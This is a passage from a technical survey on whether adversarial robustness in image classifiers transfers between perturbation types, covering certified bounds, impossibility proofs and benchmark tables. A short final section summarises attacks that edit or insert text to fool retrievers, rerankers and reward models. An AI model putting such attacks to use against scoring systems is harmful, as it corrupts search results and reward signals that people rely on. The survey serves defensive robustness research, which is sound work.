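These are the largest balls that fit, so containment cannot prove robustness at a larger radius. The last row is especially weak because an $L_\infty$ guarantee of 4/255 does not cover changing even a single value by five brightness steps.

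Shifting a picture with a sharp edge by one pixel takes it outside the usual $L_\infty$ ball, and can easily take it outside an $L_2$ ball as well. If a vertical edge between black and white runs from top to bottom, the shift changes 672 values (224 pixels in three colours) by 1, the full range, so its $L_2$ size is $\sqrt{672} \approx 26$. Even an edge four pixels tall gives an $L_2$ size of 3.5, outside a ball of radius 3. In a detailed photograph whose neighbouring values typically differ by 0.1, the shift has an $L_2$ size of about 39.

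By contrast, if a picture fades smoothly from black to white across its width, shifting it by one pixel changes each value by about 1.1 brightness steps (ignoring the newly exposed column). The change has an $L_2$ size of about 1.7, so it lies inside both an $L_2$ ball of radius 3 and an $L_\infty$ ball of radius 4/255. The same guarantee can therefore cover a shift of one picture but not of another. A robust classifier may well handle the shifted photograph too, but robustness within these balls doesn't prove that it will.

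### Combining two guarantees

Two guarantees together can prove more than either does alone. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p ≥ 1*, consider a classifier whose answer is constant throughout an $L_1$ ball of radius $\epsilon_1$ and an $L_\infty$ ball of radius $\epsilon_\infty$ around the same input. They assume that there are at least two input values and that $\epsilon_\infty < \epsilon_1 < d\,\epsilon_\infty$, so neither ball contains the other. For any $p$ between 1 and infinity, the answer is then also constant within an $L_p$ distance of

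$$\left(\epsilon_\infty^p + (d-1)\,t^p\right)^{1/p}, \quad \text{where } t = \frac{\epsilon_1 - \epsilon_\infty}{d-1}$$

A perturbation is outside both balls only if it changes some value by more than $\epsilon_\infty$ and the sizes of its changes add up to more than $\epsilon_1$. The smallest perturbation in $L_2$ norm that reaches both limits changes one value by $\epsilon_\infty$ and spreads the rest of $\epsilon_1$ evenly over the others. For MNIST digits with an $L_1$ radius of 1 and an $L_\infty$ radius of 0.1, this gives an $L_2$ radius of 0.105. The $L_\infty$ guarantee alone gives 0.1, so adding the $L_1$ guarantee increases the radius very little.

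Robustness to both balls implies much more if the classifier is affine, meaning that each class score is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. The inputs that receive a given label then form a convex set, which contains every point on the straight line between any two of its members. For example, the midpoint between changing one pixel of a digit by 1 and changing all 784 by 0.1 changes one pixel by 0.55 and the others by 0.05, which is far outside both balls. An affine classifier that withstands both original changes must also withstand this one.

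Croce and Hein calculated exactly how far this argument reaches. An affine classifier with both guarantees also has an $L_p$ guarantee of radius

$$\frac{\epsilon_1}{\left(\epsilon_1/\epsilon_\infty - \alpha + \alpha^q\right)^{1/q}}$$

where $\alpha$ is the fractional part of $\epsilon_1/\epsilon_\infty$ and $1/p + 1/q = 1$. When the ratio is a whole number, the $L_2$ radius is simply $\sqrt{\epsilon_1 \epsilon_\infty}$. For the digits, that is 0.316, three times the radius without the affine assumption. For CIFAR-10 with radii of 2 and 2/255, it is 0.125 instead of 0.037.

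Many common neural networks are affine only in pieces. They divide the input space into regions, each with its own weights. Croce and Hein therefore apply the formula within the region around a correctly classified input. They replace $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_\infty$ with the $L_1$ and $L_\infty$ distances from that input to the nearest boundary where either the network's weights or its answer changes. If a network is robust to every change in both balls but its weights change many times inside them, only the weaker bound holds.

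They then trained networks to push both kinds of boundary away from the training pictures, and certified each network against $L_1$, $L_2$ and $L_\infty$ changes together. On CIFAR-10, with radii of 2, 0.1 and 2/255, their network had a certified accuracy of 35.4%, while none of the ten networks trained in other ways exceeded 2%. But its accuracy on unchanged pictures was only 53.0%, compared with 76.7% after ordinary training.

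However, a missing certificate does not show that an attack would succeed. On MNIST, an $L_\infty$ adversarially trained network had zero certified accuracy against the three norms together, yet it misclassified only 4.7% of the digits under attack. Its robustness may have transferred quite well, even though no one could prove it.

*Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning* (2021) uses the affine result to shorten adversarial training. It trains only against $L_1$ and $L_\infty$, the two extreme norms, on the assumption that robustness to the norms in between will follow. The theorem covers only affine classifiers, so for a real network this assumption is reasonable but unproven.

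### When robustness to one set excludes the other

Croce and Hein start from a classifier that is already robust in both balls, but an accurate classifier of this kind may not exist. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, construct a task for which it does not. The label $y$ is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and each input has one strong feature and $d$ weak ones:

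$$x_0 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } p_0 \\ -y & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}, \qquad x_1, \ldots, x_d \sim N(y\eta,\, 1)$$

Here $\eta$ is a constant divided by $\sqrt{d}$, so each weak feature carries almost no information about the label, but together they can carry a lot. With $d = 10{,}000$, $\eta = 0.03$ and $p_0 = 0.95$, we can calculate the accuracy of three simple classifiers under an $L_\infty$ attack of radius $2\eta = 0.06$ and an $L_1$ attack of radius 2.

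| Classifier | Unchanged | $L_\infty$ attack | $L_1$ attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of $x_0$ | 95% | 95% | 0% |
| Sign of the sum of the weak features | 99.9% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| Always 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The $L_\infty$ attacker can shift every weak feature by 0.06, which moves their sum by 600 and reverses it, but cannot change the sign of $x_0$. The $L_1$ attacker can reverse $x_0$ but can move the sum by only 2. Tramèr and Boneh prove that no classifier, however complicated, can average more than 50% over the two attacks. The proof has three steps:

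1. Let the $L_\infty$ attacker subtract $2y\eta$ from every weak feature. The weak features now have exactly the distribution they would have under the opposite label, while $x_0$ still fits the original one.
2. Let the $L_1$ attacker reverse the sign of $x_0$. Now $x_0$ fits the opposite label, while the weak features fit the original one.
3. Compare an input labelled 1 after the $L_\infty$ attack with an input labelled −1 after the $L_1$ attack. In both, $x_0$ points to 1 and the weak features point to −1, with identical distributions. A classifier must therefore answer "1" equally often on both, and each such answer is right for one and wrong for the other.

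Let $a$ be the probability that the classifier outputs 1 on these inputs, and let $b$ be the same probability when $x_0$ points to −1 and the weak features point to 1. Accuracy is $\frac{1}{2}(1 + a - b)$ under the $L_\infty$ attack and $\frac{1}{2}(1 + b - a)$ under the $L_1$ attack. These accuracies always add up to 1, and stronger attacks within the same balls can only lower the total.

The theorem depends on defining robustness as accuracy against the original label. It would not hold if robustness meant only that predictions stay the same, because a classifier that always answers "1" is perfectly stable under both attacks. With the numbers above, anyone who weighed all 10,001 features correctly after the $L_\infty$ attack would nearly always conclude that the opposite label was more likely. If the true label is the one the features best support, the attack changes it, and a classifier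 is correct to change its answer.

A second theorem concerns $L_\infty$ noise and small rotations or shifts. Tramèr and Boneh arrange the features in a grid, add a little noise to $x_0$ and let the attacker move it to any of $N$ positions. For example, shifts of up to three pixels in each direction give 49 positions. A classifier that ignores all $N$ positions can resist the move, but it has to rely on the weak features, which the $L_\infty$ attacker controls. The average error over the two attacks is at least 1/2 minus a term proportional to $1/\sqrt{N}$.

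Tramèr and Boneh acknowledge that such distributions are much simpler than real data. The proof works only if the two attackers can make inputs with different labels indistinguishable, which would be difficult with photographs. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, the radii were 4/255 for $L_\infty$ and about 7.8 for $L_1$. With these radii, the attackers can make two pictures identical only if the amounts by which their pixel values differ beyond 4/255 add up to about 7.8 or less. For unrelated photographs, the total is usually in the hundreds.

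The experiments also found that robustness to $L_\infty$ attacks and robustness to $L_1$ attacks conflict, but are far from mutually exclusive. Networks trained and tested against a single attack got 71.0% for $L_\infty$ and 66.2% for $L_1$, so one network could be expected to get at most 66.2% against an attacker who can choose either. A network trained on the worse of the two attacks for each picture got 61.1%.

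An attacker might also mix the two sets, using a share $\beta$ of one radius and $1 - \beta$ of the other. Against an affine classifier, mixing two kinds of $L_p$ noise doesn't strengthen the attack, for the same reason that Croce and Hein's guarantee extends beyond the two balls. Against neural networks, it lowered accuracy only from 61.1% to 58.0%. But Tramèr and Boneh prove that mixing $L_\infty$ noise with rotations and shifts can be strictly stronger than using either alone, even against a linear classifier. A classifier can therefore be robust to each set separately and still be vulnerable to a mixture of smaller changes from both. Mixing noise with rotations and shifts lowered accuracy from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST.

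### A bound for unforeseen attacks

Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, ask how much worse a classifier can do when the attacker has more options than its developers expected. They call the perturbation set used in training the *source*, $S$, and the attacker's set the *target*, $T$. If $T$ lies inside $S$, a classifier that is robust to $S$ is also robust to $T$. An attack is *unforeseen* if $T$ contains $S$ and more, such as pixel noise plus shifts when training used only pixel noise.

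They split the classifier into a feature extractor $h$, which turns a picture into a list of numbers, and a final step that turns the list into class scores. The *variation* of $h$ on a set is the largest distance between the lists for any two pictures in the set, averaged over starting pictures:

$$V(h, T) = \mathbb{E}_x \max_{x_1, x_2 \in T(x)} \|h(x_1) - h(x_2)\|_2$$

Let $L_S$ and $L_T$ be the average worst-case losses on the two sets. If the final step can change its output by at most $\kappa$ per unit of distance, and the loss can change by at most $\rho$ per unit of output, then

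$$L_T - L_S \leq \rho\, \kappa\, V(h, T)$$

The worst picture in $S$ and the worst picture in $T$ both belong to $T$, so their lists can't be further apart than the largest distance between the lists of any two pictures in $T$. The two constants convert that distance into a difference in loss.

The bound is correct but can be too loose to be useful. Suppose $h$ is the whole network, so its list is the class scores and $\kappa = 1$. For the standard training loss, $\rho$ is $\sqrt{2}$. If the scores vary by 2 units on average, the bound allows the loss to rise by 2.8. A misclassified picture has a loss of at least 0.69, so every picture could be misclassified when the average loss is 0.69 or more. Even if the loss on $S$ is zero, the bound guarantees some accuracy on $T$ only when the variation is below about 0.5.

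Using the bound also requires knowing the variation on $T$, which nobody can measure before the attack is known. Dai and colleagues therefore assume an *expansion function* $s$ that satisfies $V(h, T) \leq s(V(h, S))$ for every feature extractor the training could produce. The function $s$ must be increasing, never fall below its input, and approach zero as its input does. Lowering the variation on $S$ then also lowers the bound for $T$, even when $T$ is unknown.

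The result depends mostly on this assumption. For linear feature extractors with a limit on how unevenly they stretch different directions, Dai and colleagues prove that $s$ exists when the source is one norm ball and the target adds another. Doubling the radius of a ball, for example, exactly doubles the variation. But if $S$ contains only the original picture, its variation is always zero and can't be used to bound the variation over $T$. The same problem arises whenever a network can ignore every change in $S$ and still react to another change in $T$, as when a network that ignores brightness responds strongly to shifts.

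The assumption can fail even for two balls in the same norm. The digit classifier that turns every pixel above 0.5 white and all others black has no variation at radius 0.4 on purely black and white digits. At radius 0.6, an attacker can switch any pixel between black and white, so no expansion function can cover a class of networks that includes this classifier.

Dai and colleagues say it is unclear whether expansion functions exist for neural networks, but they offer some evidence that they might. For each source norm, they measured 315 saved versions of one network design, taken from 15 training runs. In all four pairs of $L_2$ and $L_\infty$ sets they tried, a straight line with a fairly small slope bounded the variation on the target. This pattern held among networks trained in similar ways, but it might not hold for another network or for a target with rotations or fog.

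The theory did lead to a useful training method, which adds the variation on $S$ to the loss. On CIFAR-10 with $L_\infty$ training, this method raised accuracy under a union of several attacks from 2.5% to 12.6%, but accuracy on unchanged pictures fell from 82.8% to 72.9%.

### Reusing the methods on a learned set

Reuse means building a defence for the new set directly, so robustness doesn't have to transfer from the old one. This is easiest when a formula with a few settings describes the change, as with rotations. Nobody can write such a formula for fog or a change of lighting, but people can collect examples. In *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, Wong and Kolter (2020) learn the formula from pairs of pictures, where each pair contains an original and a changed version.

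Their model is a *conditional variational autoencoder*, which consists of several networks trained together:

1. An encoder reads both pictures and summarises the change as a list of hidden numbers, $z$.
2. A generator $g$ takes the original picture and $z$, and tries to rebuild the changed picture.
3. Training reduces the rebuilding error and also keeps $z$ close to a range that another network predicts from the original alone.

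After rescaling the hidden numbers so that this range is centred on zero, Wong and Kolter define the perturbation set as

$$U(x) = \{g(z, x) : \|z\|_2 \leq \epsilon\}$$

This approach replaces the norm ball of pixel changes with a norm ball of latent vectors $z$, whose radius $\epsilon$ is large enough to include the encoding of every changed picture in a held-out sample. PGD can then search over $z$, and randomized smoothing can add Gaussian noise to $z$, with almost no change to either method.

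For CIFAR-10, they used 12 kinds of blur, weather and digital corruption at the highest strength. Half of the corrupted pictures had latent vectors of norm 3.9 or less. Within that radius, adversarial training gave 66.1% robust accuracy, compared with 37.2% for a network trained directly on the corrupted pictures. Smoothing certified 39.4% of the pictures at radius 3.9 and none at 10.2. Most of the defocus blur and JPEG compression falls within radius 3.9, but most of the fog, frost and snow lies beyond 5.

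Like manifold smoothing, these certificates need the original picture, but a system in use receives only the changed one. The proof carries over to the changed picture if a change by $z$ followed by a change by $v$ is the same as one change by $z + v$. *GSmooth* (2022) calls such transformations *additive* and gives shifts and Gaussian blur as examples. Li and colleagues use a weaker condition. They call a transformation *resolvable* if two changes in a row equal a single change of the same kind, whose settings can be computed from the settings of the first two by a well-behaved rule. Changes of brightness and contrast satisfy this condition, and *General Lipschitz* (2023) extends certification to sequences of different resolvable transformations. Wong and Kolter's training does not ensure that a learned generator satisfies either condition.

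### Real changes that the generator cannot produce

Even a perfect certificate on a learned set covers only pictures that the generator can produce. Wong and Kolter therefore search the ball of hidden numbers for the closest match to the real changed picture in each test pair. On the CIFAR-10 corruptions, the mean squared error per colour value was about 0.005. If the values run from 0 to 1, that is a typical difference of 18 brightness steps and an $L_2$ distance of about 3.9. If the values were first rescaled to have a variance of 1, as is common, the distance is about 1. Either distance is at least about twice the usual $L_2$ radius of 0.5 for CIFAR-10, and the real fogged or blurred picture is typically outside the certified set.

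Certifying a small ball of pixel changes around every generated picture could close the gap, as Li and colleagues did around sample angles of rotation. Each ball's radius would have to exceed the distance to the real picture, and an $L_2$ radius of 1 is already demanding on CIFAR-10. The measured distance is also only an average over test pairs. Wong and Kolter prove that the error is small for any pair on which the model's training objective is good enough, but a picture with a new kind of snow may not belong to such a pair.

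Trained generators reproduce some kinds of change poorly. When Wong and Kolter trained generators on $L_\infty$ noise of radius 0.3 on MNIST, the closest match had an error of at least 0.25, hardly better than the 0.32 for a random output. For rotated, resized and moved digits, the closest match had an error of 0.11, compared with 0.54 for a random output. Independent noise on hundreds of pixels can't be described by a short list of numbers, as a rotation can, so the ordinary norm ball remains the better definition for such noise.

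The classifier may still classify inputs correctly after changes that the certificate doesn't cover. On three kinds of corruption absent from training, the adversarially trained network got 89.9% right, compared with 68.1% after ordinary training. This is encouraging evidence that robustness transfers, but the test measured accuracy on fixed pictures, not on the worst ones an attacker could find.

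The learned set can also be too large. Wong and Kolter prefer a large radius so that the set doesn't leave out real changes, but their theorems don't limit how strange the images in the set may be. A generator can be accurate on average and still turn a frog into an unrecognisable blur, or into something like a deer, at a few values of $z$. PGD can find these values because it searches for the highest loss, and adversarial training then trains the classifier to label the resulting images "frog".

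## How far robustness transfers in experiments

For most pairs of changes to photographs, neither containment nor Tramèr and Boneh's theorem settles whether robustness transfers, so researchers train a classifier against one kind of attack and test it against others.

### Five kinds of attack at 32 strengths

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, used five kinds of attack: $L_\infty$, $L_2$ and $L_1$ noise, elastic deformations, and changes to the numbers that a JPEG file stores. Each kind came in six or seven strengths, for 32 attacks in all. For each kind, they trained several ResNet-50 networks (a standard design) on 100 of ImageNet's classes, using a different maximum attack strength for each network. They then tested every network against every attack.

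Kang and colleagues tested attacks at many strengths because results at a single strength can be misleading. Almost any network withstands a very weak attack and almost none withstands a very strong one, so the apparent amount of transfer depends on the strength chosen. They showed that they could make the $L_1$ and elastic attacks look stronger than they did in the full results by picking the ranges of strength unevenly. They therefore relied only on patterns that held across a whole range.

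Robustness to elastic deformations, for example, transferred poorly. Training against elastic attacks of strength 4 or higher generally raised accuracy against strong elastic attacks but lowered it against the other four kinds of attack. The researchers were not sure that their elastic attack found the worst deformations, so they may have overestimated elastic robustness. But a weak elastic attack would not explain the lower accuracy against the other kinds.

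$L_2$ training did slightly better overall than the more popular $L_\infty$ training. It gave slightly lower accuracy against $L_\infty$ attacks and higher accuracy against everything else.

All of these attacks aimed for a wrong label picked at random. In the usual test, any wrong label counts as a success. That makes the attacker's task easier, so the networks would probably have done worse.

### A score for unforeseen attacks

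OpenAI's announcement *Testing robustness against unforeseen adversaries* (August 2019) introduced a score for robustness to attacks not used in a defence's training. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in the paper of the same title, built the ImageNet-UA benchmark around this score. Developers may train on $L_\infty$ or $L_2$ noise, but the test uses six other attacks: $L_1$ noise, elastic deformations, JPEG changes, fog, snow and Gabor noise, which covers the picture with patches of stripes. The fog and snow come from programs like those that draw artificial weather, but the attacker chooses the settings. The most harmful snowflakes were fainter than random ones.

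For an attack $A$ and a network $M$, the score compares accuracy at six strengths with the best accuracy that adversarial training against $A$ itself achieved:

$$\text{UAR}(A) = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \text{Acc}(A, \epsilon_k, M)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \text{ATA}(A, \epsilon_k)}$$

Acc is the network's accuracy under the attack, and ATA (adversarial training accuracy) is the best specialist's accuracy under the same attack. A score of 100 means the network withstands the attack as well as networks trained for it. For $L_\infty$, the specialists got 84.6% right at a radius of 1/255 and 12.9% at 32/255, averaging 60.5% over the six radii. An $L_\infty$ score of 7.3 therefore corresponds to an average accuracy of about 4.4%.

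The last column of the table is the mean score over the six unforeseen attacks. The paper measures $L_2$ radii on a brightness scale from 0 to 255, and the table gives them on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Training | Unchanged pictures | $L_\infty$ score | $L_2$ score | Mean, unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 17.2 | 14.0 |
| $L_\infty$, 1/255 | 86.2% | 46.4 | 54.2 | 30.7 |
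| $L_\infty$, 2/255 | 85.5% | 59.8 | 64.4 | 36.9 |
| $L_\infty$, 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 73.6 | 42.3 |
| $L_\infty$, 8/255 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 72.0 | 42.2 |
| $L_\infty$, 16/255 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 60.0 | 37.5 |
| $L_\infty$, 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 41.9 | 31.8 |
| $L_2$, 1.2 | 85.9% | 49.7 | 60.1 | 33.3 |
| $L_2$, 4.7 | 82.3% | 72.9 | 82.0 | 46.8 |
| $L_2$, 9.4 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 88.5 | 50.7 |
| $L_2$, 18.8 | 68.3% | 80.4 | 87.7 | 50.5 |

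$L_\infty$ training at a radius of 4/255 tripled the mean score and lowered accuracy on unchanged pictures by 2.8 points. Beyond 8/255, the $L_\infty$ score kept rising while the mean fell. A developer who used only the $L_\infty$ score would have chosen the network trained at 16/255, which is less robust to unforeseen attacks than the one trained at 4/255 and 9.4 points less accurate on unchanged pictures.

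Even at 32/255, the mean score was more than twice that of ordinary training. $L_\infty$ robustness therefore transferred, but training against larger perturbations eventually reduced the transfer. Wrong labels may explain part of the fall, since Addepalli and colleagues think perturbations of 32/255 often change the correct label of a CIFAR-10 image.

$L_2$ training at 4.7 beat $L_\infty$ training at 8/255 on both unchanged pictures and the unforeseen attacks. This is probably because, on pictures of this size, an $L_2$ ball of radius 9.4 contains every $L_\infty$ change of up to 6/255 and also allows much larger changes to a few pixels. The $L_2$-trained network's mean score of 50.7 is still far below the specialists' scores on their own attacks, which are above 80 and often above 90.

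The scores also depend on how the researchers chose the strengths. The weakest version of each attack barely lowers a specialist's accuracy. The strongest either pushes that accuracy below 25% or produces pictures that confuse people, so the original label may no longer be right. The fog attack barely gets stronger over its three highest settings, where the specialists' accuracy fell only from 68.4% to 64.7%. Using six strengths is still much better than using one. For example, one network trained on very large $L_2$ noise appeared to withstand elastic deformations until the researchers made them larger.

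### Fog, snow and other ordinary corruptions

Robustness to ordinary corruptions is a separate question from worst-case robustness, because real weather is not chosen to fool the classifier. $L_2$ training substantially raised the score on every unforeseen attack except fog. Croce and colleagues found that $L_\infty$-trained classifiers did worse than a normally trained one on foggy CIFAR-10 pictures.

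Frequency may explain why fog is different. Xie, He and Fang (2026) found in *TaFD* that norm-ball attacks concentrate on fine detail, while colour attacks make broad, smooth shifts. Fog is also broad and smooth. A classifier that has learned to ignore fine detail has to rely more on large patterns of light and dark, which fog weakens. If this explanation is right, adversarial training should help most against corruptions that add or destroy fine detail, such as noise and blur. That fits the average benefit across many corruptions, but the snow and fog results don't test the explanation directly.

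Robustness can also transfer in the other direction, from random changes to deliberate ones. AugMix, a method for handling corruptions, trains a network on random mixtures of simple alterations and uses no attack. In Kang and colleagues' tests, it raised the mean score of a ResNet-50 from 13.2 to 23.2, and accuracy on unchanged pictures rose from 94.2% to 95.1%. (These networks had trained on all thousand ImageNet classes, so their figures are not directly comparable with the table above.) The elastic score rose from 24.9 to 38.8 and the snow score from 11.9 to 24.7, but the $L_\infty$ score only reached 6.1 and the JPEG score stayed at 1.8. Training on random alterations therefore takes little computation and gives partial protection, but it is a poor substitute for adversarial training against pixel noise.

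### More attacks, and what an average hides

In October 2023, Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues published a much larger version of the paper. They wrote 19 attacks, 18 of them new, and chose eight for the main test. Four of these, JPEG, elastic, snow and Gabor, came from the earlier version. The other four overlay wood-like rings, shift the colours in horizontal bars ("glitch"), draw coloured polygons ("kaleidoscope") or merge pixels into coarse blocks. Each attack uses PGD to search a list of settings inside a norm ball, much as Wong and Kolter searched their hidden numbers. They also checked with human viewers that medium-strength versions preserved what the pictures showed.

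The new score is the average accuracy under the eight attacks at medium strength. The table uses full ImageNet and also lists the lowest of the eight accuracies.

| Network and training | Unchanged | $L_\infty$, 4/255 | Average of eight | JPEG | Kaleidoscope | Lowest of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 76.1% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-50, $L_\infty$ 8/255 | 54.5% | 38.9% | 10.0% | 6.9% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
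| ResNet-50, $L_2$ 5 | 56.1% | 34.1% | 13.9% | 39.7% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| ConvNeXt-base, $L_\infty$ 4/255 | 76.1% | 58.0% | 22.3% | 39.0% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| ViT-base, $L_\infty$ 4/255 | 76.8% | 57.1% | 25.8% | 52.6% | 8.1% | 8.1% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large, no attacks | 87.3% | 0.0% | 19.2% | 0.0% | 16.1% | 0.0% |
| DINOv2 ViT-large, no attacks | 86.1% | 15.3% | 27.7% | 14.3% | 46.2% | 14.2% |

Kaufmann and colleagues conclude that robustness to unforeseen attacks is distinct from $L_\infty$ robustness. The results for ConvNeXt-V2-large support this, with 0% accuracy under the $L_\infty$ attack but an average of 19.2% on the eight others. They also recommend $L_2$ training as a stronger baseline than $L_\infty$ training, but for the two ResNet-50 networks in the table, the whole advantage of $L_2$ training comes from the JPEG attack. Without that attack, the averages are 10.4% for $L_\infty$ training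 and 10.2% for $L_2$ training. The 32-attack experiment is better evidence for the recommendation, because $L_2$ training also helped against elastic deformations and $L_1$ noise.

The ranking at the top of the table is just as fragile. DINOv2 leads the adversarially trained ViT-base by about two points, but leaving out the kaleidoscope attack would put ViT-base three points ahead, at 28.3% against 25.1%. With so few test attacks, adding or removing one can change which kind of training seems to transfer best.

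An average also overstates worst-case accuracy. An attacker who can choose among the eight attacks for each picture does at least as much damage as the single most damaging attack, so worst-case accuracy can't exceed the figure in the last column. Even DINOv2 gets at most 14.2% right in the worst case.

### Larger networks, more data and newer designs

In 2019, size seemed to make little difference to the robustness of ordinary networks. Kang and colleagues measured mean scores of 12.0 for ResNet-18, 13.2 for ResNet-50 and 13.4 for the larger ResNeXt-101. Pretraining ResNeXt-101 on about a billion images raised its score only modestly, to 19.0, despite using roughly a thousand times more data.

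The 2023 results look more encouraging, because ordinary versions of newer designs average 15% to 19%, while ResNet-50 gets 1.6%. Kaufmann and colleagues infer that general progress in computer vision has at least partly improved unforeseen robustness. It is hard to say which part of that progress caused the improvement, because the networks differ in size, data and training method as well as design. Training the same ResNet-50 with CutMix, which pastes patches of one training picture into another, was enough to raise its score from 1.6% to 6.1%.

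Hou and Liu test one narrow kind of transfer more cleanly, from a small $L_\infty$ radius to a larger one. They repeated their experiments with a bigger network, WideResNet-28-10, and on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of downsized ImageNet pictures. The table shows accuracy at a test radius of 8/255.

| Training radius | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, WideResNet | Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-18 | Tiny-ImageNet, WideResNet |
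|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 20.5% | 14.1% | 7.2% | 3.5% |
| 2/255 | 28.7% | 28.3% | 21.5% | 15.3% |
| 4/255 | 36.6% | 39.8% | 33.5% | 33.6% |
| 8/255 | 43.1% | 45.1% | 36.8% | 39.6% |

The bigger network was two to three points better at the radius it trained on. When trained at 1/255, it was worse than the smaller one at 8/255 on both datasets. Extra capacity seems to have helped the network fit its training attacks without making it more robust to much larger ones. Two networks and one kind of attack are not enough to establish a rule, but these results don't support the idea that size alone produces transfer.

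### Training on several attacks at once

If robustness to one attack transfers poorly to others, developers can train on every attack they can think of. Kang and colleagues computed two attacks on each training picture and trained on the more harmful one. Combining $L_\infty$ and $L_2$ attacks took twice the computation of training on $L_2$ alone and raised the best mean score from 50.7 to 50.9.

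Other combinations did worse. $L_1$ training at its second-highest strength gave scores of 87 for $L_1$ and 59 for $L_\infty$. Adding $L_\infty$ attacks of 8/255 lowered these to 62 and 44. Because both scores fell, including the one for the added attack, poor optimisation is a more likely cause than a conflict between the two goals, which would raise one score while lowering the other. As the strengths increased in training on both $L_\infty$ and elastic attacks, the $L_\infty$ score fell from 68 to 35 and then rose to 69, which also looks like unstable training. Tramèr and Boneh's CIFAR-10 network, by contrast, lost little by training on both $L_\infty$ and $L_1$ noise.

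The conflict seems sharper between pixel noise and colour. Xie and colleagues trained networks on seven attacks, two using norm balls and five changing colours. The table shows CIFAR-100 results for four of the training methods. Its colour column is for ACE, one of the five colour attacks.

| Method | Unchanged | $L_\infty$, 8/255 | $L_2$, 0.5 | Colour | Mean of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average the seven losses | 73.5% | 7.3% | 24.3% | 30.3% | 25.6% |
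| MNG | 71.7% | 4.7% | 16.4% | 30.3% | 22.6% |
| RAMP | 51.3% | 25.5% | 36.7% | 2.9% | 13.3% |
| TaFD | 76.9% | 13.6% | 33.8% | 37.4% | 31.9% |

RAMP matched a network trained on $L_\infty$ attacks alone, at 25.5%, but had almost no robustness to the colour attack. MNG did the reverse. TaFD, the researchers' own method, uses frequencies to guess which group of attacks a picture has undergone, then sends the picture to a part of the network that specialises in that group.

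Xie and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for the conflict. A network's sensitivity to small $L_2$ noise is the length of its gradient $g$, which measures how fast the loss changes in each direction. To tell the classes apart, the network must respond to some direction $u$. Suppose this requires $g \cdot u \geq 20$ for $u = (3, 4)$. The shortest gradient that meets this condition is (2.4, 3.2), with length 4. If colour changes move pictures along the first axis, ignoring them requires the first entry of $g$ to be zero. The shortest gradient is then (0, 5), with length 5, so full robustness to colour makes the network 25% more sensitive to noise in this example.

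The argument is sound for very small changes, but its conclusion is weaker than Tramèr and Boneh's. It proves that there is some conflict, which may be tiny if colour has little to do with the classes. The measured conflict also varies more than it should if it were a property of the attacks. On CIFAR-10, RAMP's $L_\infty$ accuracy was 3.3% with one network design and 35.8% with another, so tuning and architecture probably account for much of the measured conflict.

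The tests were also uneven. Xie and colleagues ran the norm-ball attacks for 100 steps but kept the colour attacks at their training settings, which probably overstates robustness to colour attacks. TaFD's choice of specialist has no usable gradient, so the attacks had to approximate one. An attack that tried to fool the frequency classifier as well as change the final answer did not lower accuracy. The researchers find this reassuring, but pursuing both goals can make an attack worse at changing the answer. Because the networks had trained on all seven attacks, the results show how many attacks one network can cover, but not whether it would withstand a new one.

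Training on some attacks may transfer better than training on others. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) reports that training on Gabor noise helped against norm-ball attacks and elastic deformations, and that training on $L_1$ noise helped against geometric changes and weather. Training on JPEG changes did the most harm to robustness against other attacks, and training on wood-like rings also did widespread harm. $L_2$ training protects well against JPEG changes even though JPEG training tends to weaken robustness against other attacks, so transfer can be one-sided.

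Even $L_\infty$ and $L_2$ robustness can trade off against each other. Wang, Mo and colleagues (2025) treat this trade-off as typical in *Generalist++*, so they train a separate network for each norm and periodically average the networks' parameters. In the ImageNet-UA table, $L_\infty$ training raised both scores at radii up to 4/255, and the trade-off appeared only at larger radii.

### Search engines and reward models

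Text allows edits that have no counterpart in a norm ball, such as inserting a sentence. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) studied three kinds of models that score texts instead of classifying them: retrievers, which search a large collection for passages that answer a query; rerankers, which order the retrieved passages; and reward models, which grade a language model's answers. In most of the attacks, an attacker edits an irrelevant passage until it ranks first, or a bad answer until it outscores a good one.

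The table gives results for rerankers. The first three columns show the average number of edits an attack needed, with failures counted as 512, so higher is better. The last two show how often an attack succeeded by inserting text, so lower is better. A sentence insertion succeeds if the unrelated text raises a relevant passage's score. "$L_2$ noise" means noise within an $L_2$ ball around the token embeddings.

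| Training | Character and word edits | Gradient-guided swaps | Plausible word swaps | Inserted sentence | Inserted query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 122 | 62 | 88 | 21.1% | 3.08% |
| Character and word edits | 270 | 106 | 115 | 23.0% | 3.05% |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 202 | 178 | 111 | 21.8% | 2.96% |
| $L_2$ noise | 168 | 76 | 91 | 20.1% | 3.29% |
| Inserted text | 112 | 52 | 83 | 0.20% | 0.03% |
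| All four | 273 | 151 | 116 | 0.32% | 0.03% |

Norm-ball training gave some robustness to character and word edits, a little to the other swaps and almost none to inserted text. Training on inserted text stopped nearly all such attacks but made the reranker slightly easier to fool with edits. In reward models, it also helped against edits, raising the number of character and word edits needed to fool the model from 98 to 163. Transfer between the same two kinds of change can therefore depend on the type of model.

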